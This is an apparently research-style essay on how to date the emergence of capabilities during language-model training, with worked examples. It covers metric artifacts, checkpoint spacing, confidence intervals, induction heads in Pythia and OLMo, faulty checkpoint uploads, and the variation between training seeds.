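| The capability is new | The model could not check sums at the stated level before, and now it can | Tests of an earlier and a later checkpoint, with serious attempts at elicitation on the earlier one |
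| The change was fast | Most of the improvement took up a small part of the run | Several checkpoints during the rise |
| The change was discontinuous | The model went from one level to another with nothing in between | Ever finer checkpoints that never show an intermediate level |

To claim that a capability emerged at a particular point in training, a researcher needs to show that it is new and state the interval in which it appeared. Suppose a model's accuracy on sums rises steadily from 5% at step 10,000 to 90% at step 60,000. If having the capability means getting half the sums right, the model gained it at about step 36,500, even though its accuracy rose gradually. A researcher with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps can place that point between steps 36,000 and 37,000.

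Saved checkpoints can't establish that a change was discontinuous, only that it took less time than the gap between two of them. A discontinuity in a model's answers can also be trivial. If a model always gives its most likely answer, its response to a single sum switches from "24" to "22" at one particular step, even if the probabilities of the two answers have been converging for thousands of steps.

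### How scoring can make a smooth change look sharp

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Their argument was about model size, and it has five steps:

1. As models get larger, their average loss per token falls smoothly. The paper illustrates this with a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative.
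2. The chance of getting one token right is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L.
4. A small test set can't distinguish a very low score from zero.
5. Researchers have tested few large models, so their plots have few points where the curve rises.

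Take an answer that is ten tokens long.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Expected successes in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 60 |

Raising the per-token chance by 30 points, from 0.50 to 0.80, adds only 11 points to the all-or-nothing score, while raising it another 15 points, to 0.95, adds 49. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would score zero about 91% of the time and appear to have no ability.

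The formula assumes that errors are independent, which the paper acknowledges is false. If a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 made all its mistakes in the same half of its answers, the other half would be perfect and the distortion would disappear. How much the metric distorts a real curve therefore depends on how the errors cluster.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in small networks that compress and rebuild images. These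 networks improved smoothly by average error, but abruptly when the score counted only images whose error fell below a cut-off.

On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often the benchmark uses those metrics. The result for the LaMDA models is more direct, because their jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the models with the Brier score, the squared error of a model's probabilities.

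*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of this debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), raises several objections. Edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as one wrong token despite an error of 7,000. The plot that shows accuracy improving smoothly with more test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. With only four models, and a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two, the data can't show much about the shape of the curve.

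The survey also cites a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score that gives partial credit for matching phrases. This objection is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU is itself a sharp metric, partly because an output with no matching four-word sequence can score zero however many single words match.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets their argument as a claim about predictability, not a rejection of all-or-nothing metrics. This interpretation seems right, since someone who needs a correct total gets little from an answer with nine of ten digits correct. If the capability is defined as getting at least half of all ten-token answers completely right, a model with per-token accuracy of 0.80 lacks it and a model with 0.95 has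 it.

### From model size to training time

The formula p^L applies whether p rises because the models are larger or because one model has trained for longer. Suppose per-token success rises linearly from 0.5 at step 0 to 1 at step 10,000. By step 5,000 it has risen halfway, to 0.75, but the model gets under 6% of ten-token answers right. The all-or-nothing score doesn't pass 50% until about step 8,700.

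Berti and colleagues describe a real case of this delay, although it involves a model losing an ability. Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B on other languages, including Basque. When they left English out of the new training text, the model immediately became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy didn't fall until around step 3,000, when the decline had grown large enough to change which answer the model ranked first.

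The assumption that loss falls smoothly carries over less well to a single training run. Scaling laws describe average loss across models, but the loss on one task during a run can stay flat and then drop, as it does in sparse parity. Researchers don't have to assume smoothness within a run, though, because they can record the probability of the correct answer at every checkpoint. They may also have far more data points, such as Pythia's 154 checkpoints per model, compared with four GPT-3 models.

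### A turning point that continuous metrics preserve

The best-known reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), uses this kind of evidence. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss rather than training time. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the beginning. The other four were two sets of exam questions (MMLU and C-Eval) and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. On these, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

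For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The turning point remained. The Brier score had also improved before that point, but this was not evidence of knowledge. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and until the loss reached the threshold, the models did no better than that. They were only becoming less confident in their wrong guesses.

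Learning how to answer multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain the result, because scores on RACE, another benchmark with a similar format, rose from the start. The result is therefore good evidence that these models began to do something new on the exam questions partway through training. Du and colleagues describe a gradual climb after the threshold, so the result isn't evidence of a jump. They didn't try continuous metrics on the maths problems, where answers can run to several tokens and the argument about all-or-nothing scoring applies most directly.

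Elhady and colleagues also found that loss doesn't always predict such a rise. Two versions of Llama 2 reached almost the same loss on Basque text, but only the one with English mixed into its training data improved on the test questions, by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Berti and colleagues see this as contradicting Du and colleagues. It looks more like a limit on Du and colleagues' result, which they claimed only for models trained on the same data.

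Much of the other recent evidence in the survey doesn't concern training time. Gu and colleagues found sharp changes in validation loss, a continuous measure, when they varied the size of the model or the share of fact-heavy text in its training data. Zhao and colleagues found that the split between successful and failed seeds persists under a continuous score. By contrast, Sun and Wang examined two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 finished models and saw no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But if different families of models improve abruptly at different sizes, pooling them would produce a gradual curve.

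### Averages that hide sudden changes

Within a single run, average accuracy can rise gradually even when the model learns each skill abruptly. Suppose that a test covers 100 kinds of sum, and the model learns each kind abruptly, one every 100 steps. Average accuracy rises by one point every 100 steps. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the plot is a straight line from 0 to 100%.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a smooth loss curve is not evidence that no abrupt change took place. Most abrupt changes are too small to show in the total loss, though occasionally one is large enough, as when BERT-style models develop attention patterns that follow syntax. The review describes a study by Chang and colleagues that tracked the loss on a million individual tokens over five training runs. For some tokens, the loss rose or fell suddenly at similar points in every run.

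A continuous measure of one ability can also show a fast change. Olsson and colleagues subtracted a model's loss at the 50th token of a text from its loss at the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. This difference changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The measure has no pass mark, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the change. The change was fast compared with the whole run, but it was still far from instantaneous, since 2.5 billion tokens would be nearly 1,200 training steps in Pythia.

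Averaging can also create false plateaus. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo, who sorted benchmark questions by difficulty and compared models of different sizes. As models got larger, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. Over part of the range the two trends cancelled each other out, so average performance looked flat until both were rising. The same cancellation could happen during training, which is a reason to publish separate curves for easy and hard sums.

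### Splitting the loss by example and direction

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding changes that don't show up in the total loss. POLCA tracks the loss on each example separately, then divides each example's loss curve according to the direction in which the model's weights were moving. Each update moves the weights through a space with one dimension per weight. Researchers can split that movement into parts along chosen directions, just as they could split a walk north-east into a northward part and an eastward part.

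The contribution of direction b to the change in loss on example x is approximately

(b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ) + a correction for curvature

where b has length 1, ∇L(x) is the gradient (how steeply the loss on x changes as each weight changes) and Δθ is how far the weights moved. Suppose that the loss on one example falls by 2 per unit of movement along b, and the weights move 0.1 units that way. The contribution is −0.2. If movement along another direction contributes +0.15 over the same interval, the example's loss falls by only 0.05, and neither change is visible in its ordinary curve.

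The researchers chose the directions in which the loss surface curved most strongly, picking new ones as training went on. They added up each direction's contributions over time and grouped examples with similar curves. They looked for the point where each curve accelerated most, and called a group's breakthrough "hidden" if that point came, on average, after the total loss had flattened.

They first tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that added three-digit numbers, measuring it every 20 steps. Some digits of an answer depend on a carry from the column to the right, and they tested whether any method would group those digits together without using information about carrying.

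| What the researchers grouped | Highest share of carries in any group | Share of groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curves | 51.4% | 0% |
| Step-to-step changes in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss changes due to individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA curves | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but only POLCA produced a group made up almost entirely of carries. The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it regroups the examples for each direction and so has more chances to produce one very pure group.

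The 35.5% figure calls for more caution. Every curve has a point where it accelerates most, even if it is nearly straight or mostly noise. The formula for a hidden breakthrough is based on when that point occurs, with no minimum for how sharp the change must be. The percentage therefore isn't a count of verified jumps, though the plotted curves do show some steep changes, so the finding doesn't rest on the formula alone.

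The researchers repeated the experiment with a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename another noun moved the opposite way from the loss on similar phrases in lists. They refined these descriptions by hand, and they note that the method would take a lot of computing resources on large models because it needs frequent checkpoints and intensive calculations of curvature.

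Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough suggests a concept the model either knows or doesn't know, which is too strong a conclusion for dating a capability. In their main examples, the change is sharp along one direction, but the ordinary loss on the same tokens stays smooth, so the model's predictions for those tokens did not suddenly improve. The method can reveal separate events in how a model learns carrying, but researchers still have to use the model's answers to date when it can add numbers that need a carry.

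### Time axes and checkpoint spacing

A curve's appearance also depends on the scale of its horizontal axis. Suppose accuracy rises linearly from 0% at the start of training to 100% at step 100,000. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 100,000, every tenfold increase takes up the same width, so step 10,000, where accuracy is only 10%, is four-fifths of the way across. The curve therefore looks almost flat for most of the plot and climbs steeply in the last fifth.

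An ordinary axis can just as easily produce the opposite distortion. Accuracy that rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase in steps forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis it reaches 80% in the first tenth of the plot and then seems to level off.

Logarithmic axes are useful for showing early training in runs like Pythia's, which lasts 143,000 steps. Step 1,000 sits 0.7% of the way across a linear axis, but 58% of the way across a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. However, a logarithmic axis also makes late changes look much more abrupt than early changes that last just as long. A change from step 1,000 to step 2,000 appears about 70 times wider than one from step 100,000 to step 101,000. Step 0 can't be placed on a logarithmic axis, so the untrained baseline may be missing from the plot unless the researcher adds it separately.

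Wide spacing between checkpoints makes gradual changes look abrupt. If a model takes 10,000 steps to go from 0 to 100%, checkpoints every 1,000 steps will show the climb, while checkpoints every 20,000 steps may show 0% and then 100%. The gap between Du and colleagues' checkpoints is 17 times as long as the change that Olsson and colleagues found. Smoothing has the opposite effect. A ten-checkpoint moving average, for example, turns an instant jump into a ramp. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing distorted the early part of one published LLaMA curve that didn't fit their trend.

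### What survives a change of metric

How fast a capability emerged is the least secure finding, because even continuous metrics can disagree about it. Suppose a model chooses between "true" and "false", and the natural logarithm of the odds of the right answer rises steadily from −5 to 5 over a period of training. The probability of the right answer follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 10% to 90% in the middle 44% of that period. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that an S-shaped curve doesn't prove a phase transition (an abrupt reorganisation, like water freezing) and argues for continuous measurements inside the model. Those measurements are useful, but how sudden a change looks in them can also depend on the scale used.

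The order of two checkpoints depends less on the metric, but it can still change. A checkpoint that gets each token right with probability 0.80 will get 11% of ten-token answers entirely correct. Another might answer half the questions perfectly and get each token right only half the time on the rest. Its per-token average is lower, at 0.75, but it gets 50% of the answers entirely correct. The appropriate metric depends on whether the capability requires complete answers.

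A claimed turning point holds up if a continuous measure stays at chance level and then starts to improve, as the probability of the correct option did on MMLU and C-Eval. The same pattern in an all-or-nothing score may disappear under a continuous measure, because an all-or-nothing score can stay near zero while the model steadily improves. The sharp rises in GPT-3's arithmetic and LaMDA's multiple-choice answers disappeared when the answers were rescored. The turning point in the maths word problems has not been tested this way.

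A claim that a model began to get at least half of a stated set of sums completely right between steps 36,000 and 37,000 includes its metric, so it can be true whether the underlying change was sudden or gradual. Calling the change sudden would need further evidence, starting with a curve of the average log-probability of the correct answers on a linear time axis.

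## Putting a date and a margin of error on the change

Saved checkpoints can only narrow a change down to the interval between the last failure and the first success. In the example of the sums, that was between steps 36,000 and 37,000. If a researcher reports only "step 37,000", readers can't tell how far apart her checkpoints were.

### Two dates for the same ability

Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, a change in that gap happened between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens into training, so the latest possible date is almost twice the earliest.

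Induction seems to develop between steps 512 and 1,000 in some Pythia models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it, so the model can continue a sequence it has seen once. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* looked for induction in five series of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The best head's score rose from 0.019 at step 512 to 0.93 at step 1,000. The paper dates the change to about 2.1 billion tokens in all five series, but they agree only to within the interval between those two checkpoints. One model could have changed at 1.1 billion tokens and another at 2.0 billion.

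*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* puts induction in Pythia 1B at about 6 billion tokens, three times the estimate for the smaller model. The two results are compatible because the study examined no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000. Its interval therefore runs from 1.07 to 6.29 billion tokens and contains the smaller model's entire interval.

Another table in the same paper, made to calibrate its threshold, narrows the interval. It lists the ratio of a head's attention to the correct earlier position to its average attention elsewhere, and a head passes at a ratio of 50. At step 1,000, or 2.10 billion tokens, the best head already had a ratio of 125, so at least one head had passed. However, the 6-billion date requires three heads, and the table doesn't show how many had passed. A third table is harder to reconcile with the rest. It shows that the test found one of the three final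 induction heads at 0.5 billion tokens, but according to the text, no head passed before about 6 billion.

### When the first checkpoint already passes

The same study dates induction in OLMoE, a model with 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, to 20 billion tokens. That is OLMoE's first public checkpoint, and it already passed the induction test. Without an earlier checkpoint that failed, 20 billion is only an upper bound, so the correct wording is "by 20 billion tokens". The paper uses "at or before" in one place but elsewhere gives 20 billion as the date itself.

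The margin of error matters when researchers compare two dates. The paper reports that induction came 10 to 20 times earlier, in tokens, than attention sinks, which are heads that mostly attend to the first token regardless of the text. Those figures come from dividing the upper end of one interval by the upper end of another. Using both ends of each interval gives a much wider range.

| Model | Three induction heads (billions of tokens) | Half of all heads are sinks (billions of tokens) | Reported ratio | Ratios the intervals allow |
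|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 10 to 23 | 117 to 264 | 11.5 | 5 to 26 |
| OLMoE | 0 to 20 | 104 to 419 | 21 | 5 or more |

The intervals don't overlap, so the finding that induction came first is secure in both models. In Pythia 1B, three induction heads and the first sizeable group of sinks appear in the same interval between the paper's chosen checkpoints, so their order can't be determined from those checkpoints, as the paper acknowledges.

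### Narrowing the interval

The remedy that takes the least compute is to test the public checkpoints that a study skipped. A researcher can start with the checkpoint halfway between the last failure and the first success, then repeat with whichever half contains the change. About eight tests are enough to search Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints. This works only if the model keeps passing the test after it first passes.

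Interpolation gives a single estimated date without any new tests. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) estimates when a score crosses 0.5 between two checkpoints by drawing a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. The choice of axis can change the estimate a lot. One induction head in Pythia 1B had a ratio of 3.9 at step 512 and 171.8 at step 3,000. A straight line between those points gives an estimated crossing of 50 at about step 1,200 on an ordinary axis and about step 830 on a logarithmic one.

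Dong also predicts these dates from an earlier internal change, with a median error of about 5% on six models not used in the fitting. Other thresholds and interpolation rules gave errors between 4.4% and 13.0%. For an event between steps 512 and 1,000, the interpolated date could be wrong by a third, so a 5% error would only mean that the prediction was close to that date.

Retraining the model with more frequent checkpoints gives real measurements. Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart to resolve the period when a small model scores below chance on the repeated-names test, so Dahiya and Blondin retrained the model for *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026) and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They found the lowest score at step 2,850 of the new run. The original run may have reached early changes at different times, because the two runs' losses on unseen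 text differed by 0.287 at step 1,000, although they stayed within 0.056 of each other from step 2,000 onwards.

### Four definitions of the event

The researcher also has to define what counts as the change. Here is an invented series of scores on true-or-false sums, where guessing gives 50%.

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
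| Accuracy | 50% | 52% | 61% | 54% | 57% | 63% | 74% | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Four common definitions give four different dates.

| Definition | Date |
|---|---|
| First score above 60% | Step 3,000 |
| First of two scores in a row above 60% | Step 6,000 |
| First score above half of the run's maximum | Step 1,000 |
| Best-fitting single jump between two constant levels | Step 7,000 |

Dating the change by the first checkpoint to cross the threshold is sensitive to luck, because one good result at step 3,000 sets the date. Requiring two passes in a row removes that error in this example, but consecutive checkpoints could be 100 steps apart in one study and 20,000 in another. The two-pass rule also misses an ability that appears at only one checkpoint.

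Half of the maximum is 42.5% in this example, which is worse than guessing. Measuring from chance level would fix that, but the maximum would still depend on every later checkpoint. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* used half of each run's maximum until an outlier late in one Pythia series made the rule fail. If a score rises to 10 and stays there except for a single reading of 25 near the end, for example, the threshold becomes 12.5 and the real rise no longer counts. The same problem had already occurred in the study's grokking experiments. The study switched to a fixed threshold and, for models trained as part of the study, required two readings in a row to pass it.

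A fitted change point uses the whole curve, so one lucky score affects it less. But the method will find a jump in any curve, including a straight line. If accuracy rises steadily for 100,000 steps, the best-fitting jump is at step 50,000. If training had stopped at step 60,000, the best fit would have been at step 30,000, even though the first 60,000 steps would be the same. A researcher should at least check that a jump fits better than a steady rise.

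### Abilities that disappear again

All four definitions can mislead if the model later loses the ability. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters and gave it eight tests of sentence structure. On three of them, performance peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell in all five seeds. Scores for ending a sentence fell from 74% to 24%, for continuing after a modal verb such as "can" from 87% to 66%, and for adjective order from 89% to 64%.

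With a threshold of 70%, the model gained and lost all three abilities, but with a threshold of 60%, it lost only the first. A researcher who compared the untrained model with the finished one might have concluded that it never learned to end sentences.

Larger models can also lose abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* found that Pythia-70M's induction score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens. Researchers should report a separate interval for a loss, from the last success to the first failure. If the score crosses the threshold repeatedly, they should publish the whole series, since no single date describes it.

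Tracing the finished model's components back through training gives another kind of date. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found two of Pythia 1B's three final induction heads by 6 billion tokens, but all three only by 80 billion. OLMoE's four final heads weren't all present until 1,677 billion tokens, and its two strongest early heads had lost the induction pattern by the end of training. These late dates mark when all the heads used by the finished model were present, but the ability to continue a repeated sequence came much earlier.

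### Errors in the score become errors in the date

A score from a limited number of test questions is an estimate. How far an error in it moves the date depends on how quickly the score is rising:

error in the date ≈ error in the score ÷ rate of improvement

In the example of the sums, accuracy rose by 1.7 points per 1,000 steps and passed 50% at about step 36,500. With 400 test questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of about 4.9 points. Dividing by 1.7 gives a margin of about 2,900 steps either way, so checkpoints 1,000 steps apart give a false impression of precision. To date the change to within 500 steps from scores at single checkpoints, the researcher would need about 13,000 questions. (If her claim is only about the 400 sums she tested, this error doesn't arise.)

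A fast change is easier to date. If accuracy jumps from 10% to 90% between two checkpoints, an error of five points doesn't affect the date, and neither does the choice of a threshold from 20% to 80%.

Resampling can measure the error directly. The researcher draws 400 questions at random from her original 400, allowing repeats, then recalculates the score at every checkpoint and finds the onset again. After 1,000 repetitions, she has a range of onsets. If she uses a probe, she should also retrain it each time with a new seed and a new split of the training data. Changing the split alone moved one of Reblitz-Richardson's onsets from step 4,000 to step 7,000.

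Suppose 95% of her onsets fall at the checkpoints from step 34,000 to 40,000. An onset at 34,000 means the model changed after the checkpoint at 33,000, so the full interval runs from step 33,000 to 40,000.

Thresholds based on random data can also be unstable if they use the largest random value. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compared the attention ratios of real induction heads with ratios for randomly chosen positions, using 500 draws at each of five checkpoints. The 99th percentile of the random ratios stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, but the largest ratio varied from 7 to 768. If a head had to exceed the largest random ratio, induction would have counted as present at step 1,000, absent at 5,000, present at 20,000 and absent again at 80,000. The paper sensibly prefers the 99th percentile.

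### Searching many checkpoints

Testing more checkpoints gives a researcher more chances to find a lucky result. Suppose a model without the ability has a 5% chance of passing at any given checkpoint. Over 100 checkpoints, the chance of at least one pass is 99%. The chance of two passes in a row somewhere among them is about 21%, and of three in a row about 1%. These figures assume that luck at one checkpoint is independent of luck at the next, but a flaw in the test questions could produce a long series of false passes.

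The steering tests by Xun gave 48 such chances, with a cut-off of two standard deviations. If steering never worked and the results were independent and normally distributed, the expected number of false positives would be

48 × 0.0455 ≈ 2.2

Five results passed the cut-off, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 7% of the time. Four of the five were the early negative results described above.

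The fifth result was the only positive one, at step 8,000 in the 12-billion-parameter model, with a z of 2.49. In a grid of this size, chance alone would produce about one positive result above 2, and at least one result of 2.49 or higher about 26% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, would raise the cut-off to about 3.3, which none of the five results reaches.

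Some evidence supports the positive result, since Xun also found it on the development data, with a z of 2.04. If the two measurements were independent, the chance of a double pass anywhere in the grid would be only about 2.5%. But they aren't fully independent, because they share the model's weights and the probe's direction. The result was also absent at the neighbouring checkpoints, with +0.63 at step 4,000 and −0.31 at step 16,000.

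The effect was also tiny. It changed the answer score by at most 0.016, while a typical random push in the 12-billion-parameter model changed it by about 0.033. Xun agrees that the result may be noise and doesn't use it to date any change, but suggests that steering might work briefly while the model's readout reorganises. Pythia's public checkpoints between steps 4,000 and 16,000 would allow a direct test with new questions.

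### An onset test that ended undecided

Xun had also planned two tests of onset and set the measures, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the data. Under the plan, Xun could not lower a threshold or change the set of checkpoints afterwards.

One test fitted a line to onset against the logarithm of model size to check whether onsets came earlier or later in larger models. The slope was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87, and the result was judged "indeterminate". The other test fitted a line for each model size to check whether a series of developmental milestones moved in a consistent direction during training. Three of the six slopes were negative, with intervals that excluded zero, and the other three were inconclusive. Neither direction had a majority, so this result was also judged "indeterminate".

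One of the three negative slopes barely counted as negative, because its interval excluded zero by about six trillionths. Counting it as undecided would have made four of the six slopes undecided, but the verdict would have been the same.

An undecided test doesn't show that onsets are the same at every size, because with only six sizes the interval for the slope allows a shift in either direction. Xun attributes the failure to combining several processes that develop at different speeds. This explanation seems plausible, but it came after the results. A simpler difficulty is that a steering effect that hardly ever appears has no onset that can be dated. The advance plan was still useful, because without it the three negative slopes could easily have been presented as the main result.

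### Checkpoints with the wrong contents

All of this assumes that each file contains the weights from the step on its label, but many Pythia-2.8B files didn't. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, William Li (2026) examined five generations of uploads, each with a standard version and a deduplicated one, meant to be trained on text without repeated documents. The first two generations had no noticeable problems.

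| Upload | What the files contain | What a training curve would show |
|---|---|---|
| Third generation, both versions | The final checkpoint of an earlier upload, under every label | A flat line at the final score |
| Fourth generation, standard version | The same weights under every label, almost identical to the final deduplicated model | A flat line |
| Fifth generation, standard version, single-file formats | The same problem as in the fourth generation | A flat line |
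| Fifth generation, standard version, files split into parts | The deduplicated model's weights from the same step | A normal-looking curve for a different model |

A researcher using the flat-line files would find every ability of the finished model at the first checkpoint and date it to the start of training. A test at step 0 would expose the error, because an untrained model shouldn't be able to do arithmetic. The error in the last row is harder to catch because those files differ from one step to the next. To find it, she would have to compare their fingerprints with those of the deduplicated model.

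Xun found the problem before collecting results from the damaged files, discarded the affected records, and used an undamaged version for all the 2.8B measurements. With the damaged files, the time axis for that model would have been meaningless. William Li says that EleutherAI is now fixing the files and that two people from the organisation helped with the investigation.

A model's weights can be sound even if the record of its training data is wrong. William Li retrained the deduplicated model from its step-0 checkpoint on both the standard and the deduplicated text. Training on the standard text consistently gave weights closer to the published ones, though by a very small margin. Li calls this convincing but not conclusive evidence that the original developers used the wrong text. If they did, the date of a change would still be correct, but a researcher who wanted to know what the model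 had been trained on before the change might look in the wrong dataset.

Step labels can also mislead. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, a 2026 note on the released files, explains that early versions of three Pythia models used batches twice as large, so their "step1000" checkpoint came from step 500. In both the early and later versions, the model had seen about 2.1 billion tokens by that checkpoint, which is a good reason to report tokens as well as steps.

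### A sentence for reporting the date

For the sums, assuming Pythia's batch size, the researcher could write:

"In one training run, this model's accuracy on three-digit sums first exceeded 50% at two checkpoints in a row between steps 33,000 and 40,000, or 69 to 84 billion tokens. It stayed above 50% until the last checkpoint tested, at step 60,000. The range is a 95% interval that accounts for question sampling and the 1,000-step gap between checkpoints. The test had 400 questions, scored on whole answers only, with four worked examples in the prompt."

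## From one training run to a general claim

The words "In one training run" limit a report to one set of weights. To drop them, a researcher has to show that retraining the model would produce the same result, and has to say how far the claim extends. In the table, a recipe means everything that defines a training run except its seed, including the architecture, model size, training text, batch size and learning rate.

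| Scope | Example of a claim | What the researcher has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| This run | This model passed 50% on sums between steps 33,000 and 40,000 | The measurement, with new questions and probe seeds |
| This recipe | Models trained this way usually pass 50% by step 40,000 | The whole training run, with new initial weights and data orders |
| This model family | Larger Pythia models pass 50% earlier | Several runs at each of several sizes |
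| Language models in general | Models learn short sums before long ones | Runs with different architectures, training texts and settings |

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a single trained model (an artifact) from the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT 25 times, with different initial weights and data order each time. The original BERT beat all 25 on one benchmark task and did worse than them on a question-answering test. Judging the procedure by the original alone would have been misleading on both, although small differences in the training setup may explain part of the gap.

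*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) is an example of moving from a claim about one training run to a claim about the training recipe. After finding attention heads in Pythia-14M that seemed to help with ambiguous words, the researchers repeated the analysis on nine other seeds, at all 154 checkpoints.

### Why more measurements can't replace more runs

Suppose the researcher wants the average date at which a recipe produces the ability. The variance of her estimate is

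B/r + M/(r × m)

where B is the variance of the true date between runs, M is the variance of one measurement of a run's date, r is the number of runs, and m is the number of independent measurements per run. More probe seeds or test questions shrink only the part that contains M.

Suppose the true step at which a capability emerges varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3,000 steps, and each measurement adds an error with a standard deviation of 1,500 steps.

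| Design | Standard error of the average date |
|---|---|
| 1 run, measured once | 3,350 steps |
| 1 run, measured 100 times | 3,000 steps |
| 4 runs, measured once each | 1,680 steps |
| 10 runs, measured once each | 1,060 steps |

With one run, she also can't estimate the 3,000, so she can't say how uncertain her average is. For example, Sellam and colleagues' method, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples the runs as well as the test questions. If there is only one run, every resample contains that run, so the calculation shows no variation between seeds, however much there is.

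Even three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, trained one configuration with three seeds and estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Stability on one measure also did not predict stability on another. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

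### Counting successful runs

The formula for repeated failures at a task also works for repeated successes. If all n runs of a recipe produce the ability, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the recipe's success rate is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a training recipe succeeds in a single run, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 5%. The bound rises to 37% with 3 successes in 3 runs and to 74% with 10 in 10, but one failure in ten runs lowers it to 61%. Showing at the same confidence level that the recipe works at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes in a row. A recipe that fails one time in five will still succeed in three out of three runs about half the time.

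Success here must include a deadline, such as passing 50% by step 40,000. If the researcher instead wants to predict the step at which a new run will pass, the chance that it falls between the earliest and latest of n earlier runs is (n − 1)/(n + 1), assuming independent runs and no ties. For example, if three runs pass at steps 35,000, 36,000 and 38,000, the next has a 50% chance of passing between steps 35,000 and 38,000. With ten earlier runs, the chance of falling within their range is 82%.

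Runs that never pass have no emergence date, as happened with some of the small models that Baherwani and colleagues tested. Averaging only the runs that passed would make the training recipe look more dependable than it is, so the report should also give the number of runs that failed.

### Fifty Pythia runs

PolyPythias, the set of extra runs released by van der Wal and colleagues, brings the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and which examples went into each batch.

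Average accuracy followed a similar course in nearly all runs of the same size. Probes for seven language tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment, began to improve around step 1,000, and most levelled off by about step 10,000. These curves also had very similar shapes across sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99.

The runs agreed much less about individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

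κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Two runs can therefore reach the same accuracy by getting different questions right, and the step at which a run starts answering one question correctly is less likely to carry over to a new seed than the step at which its accuracy on the whole test rises.

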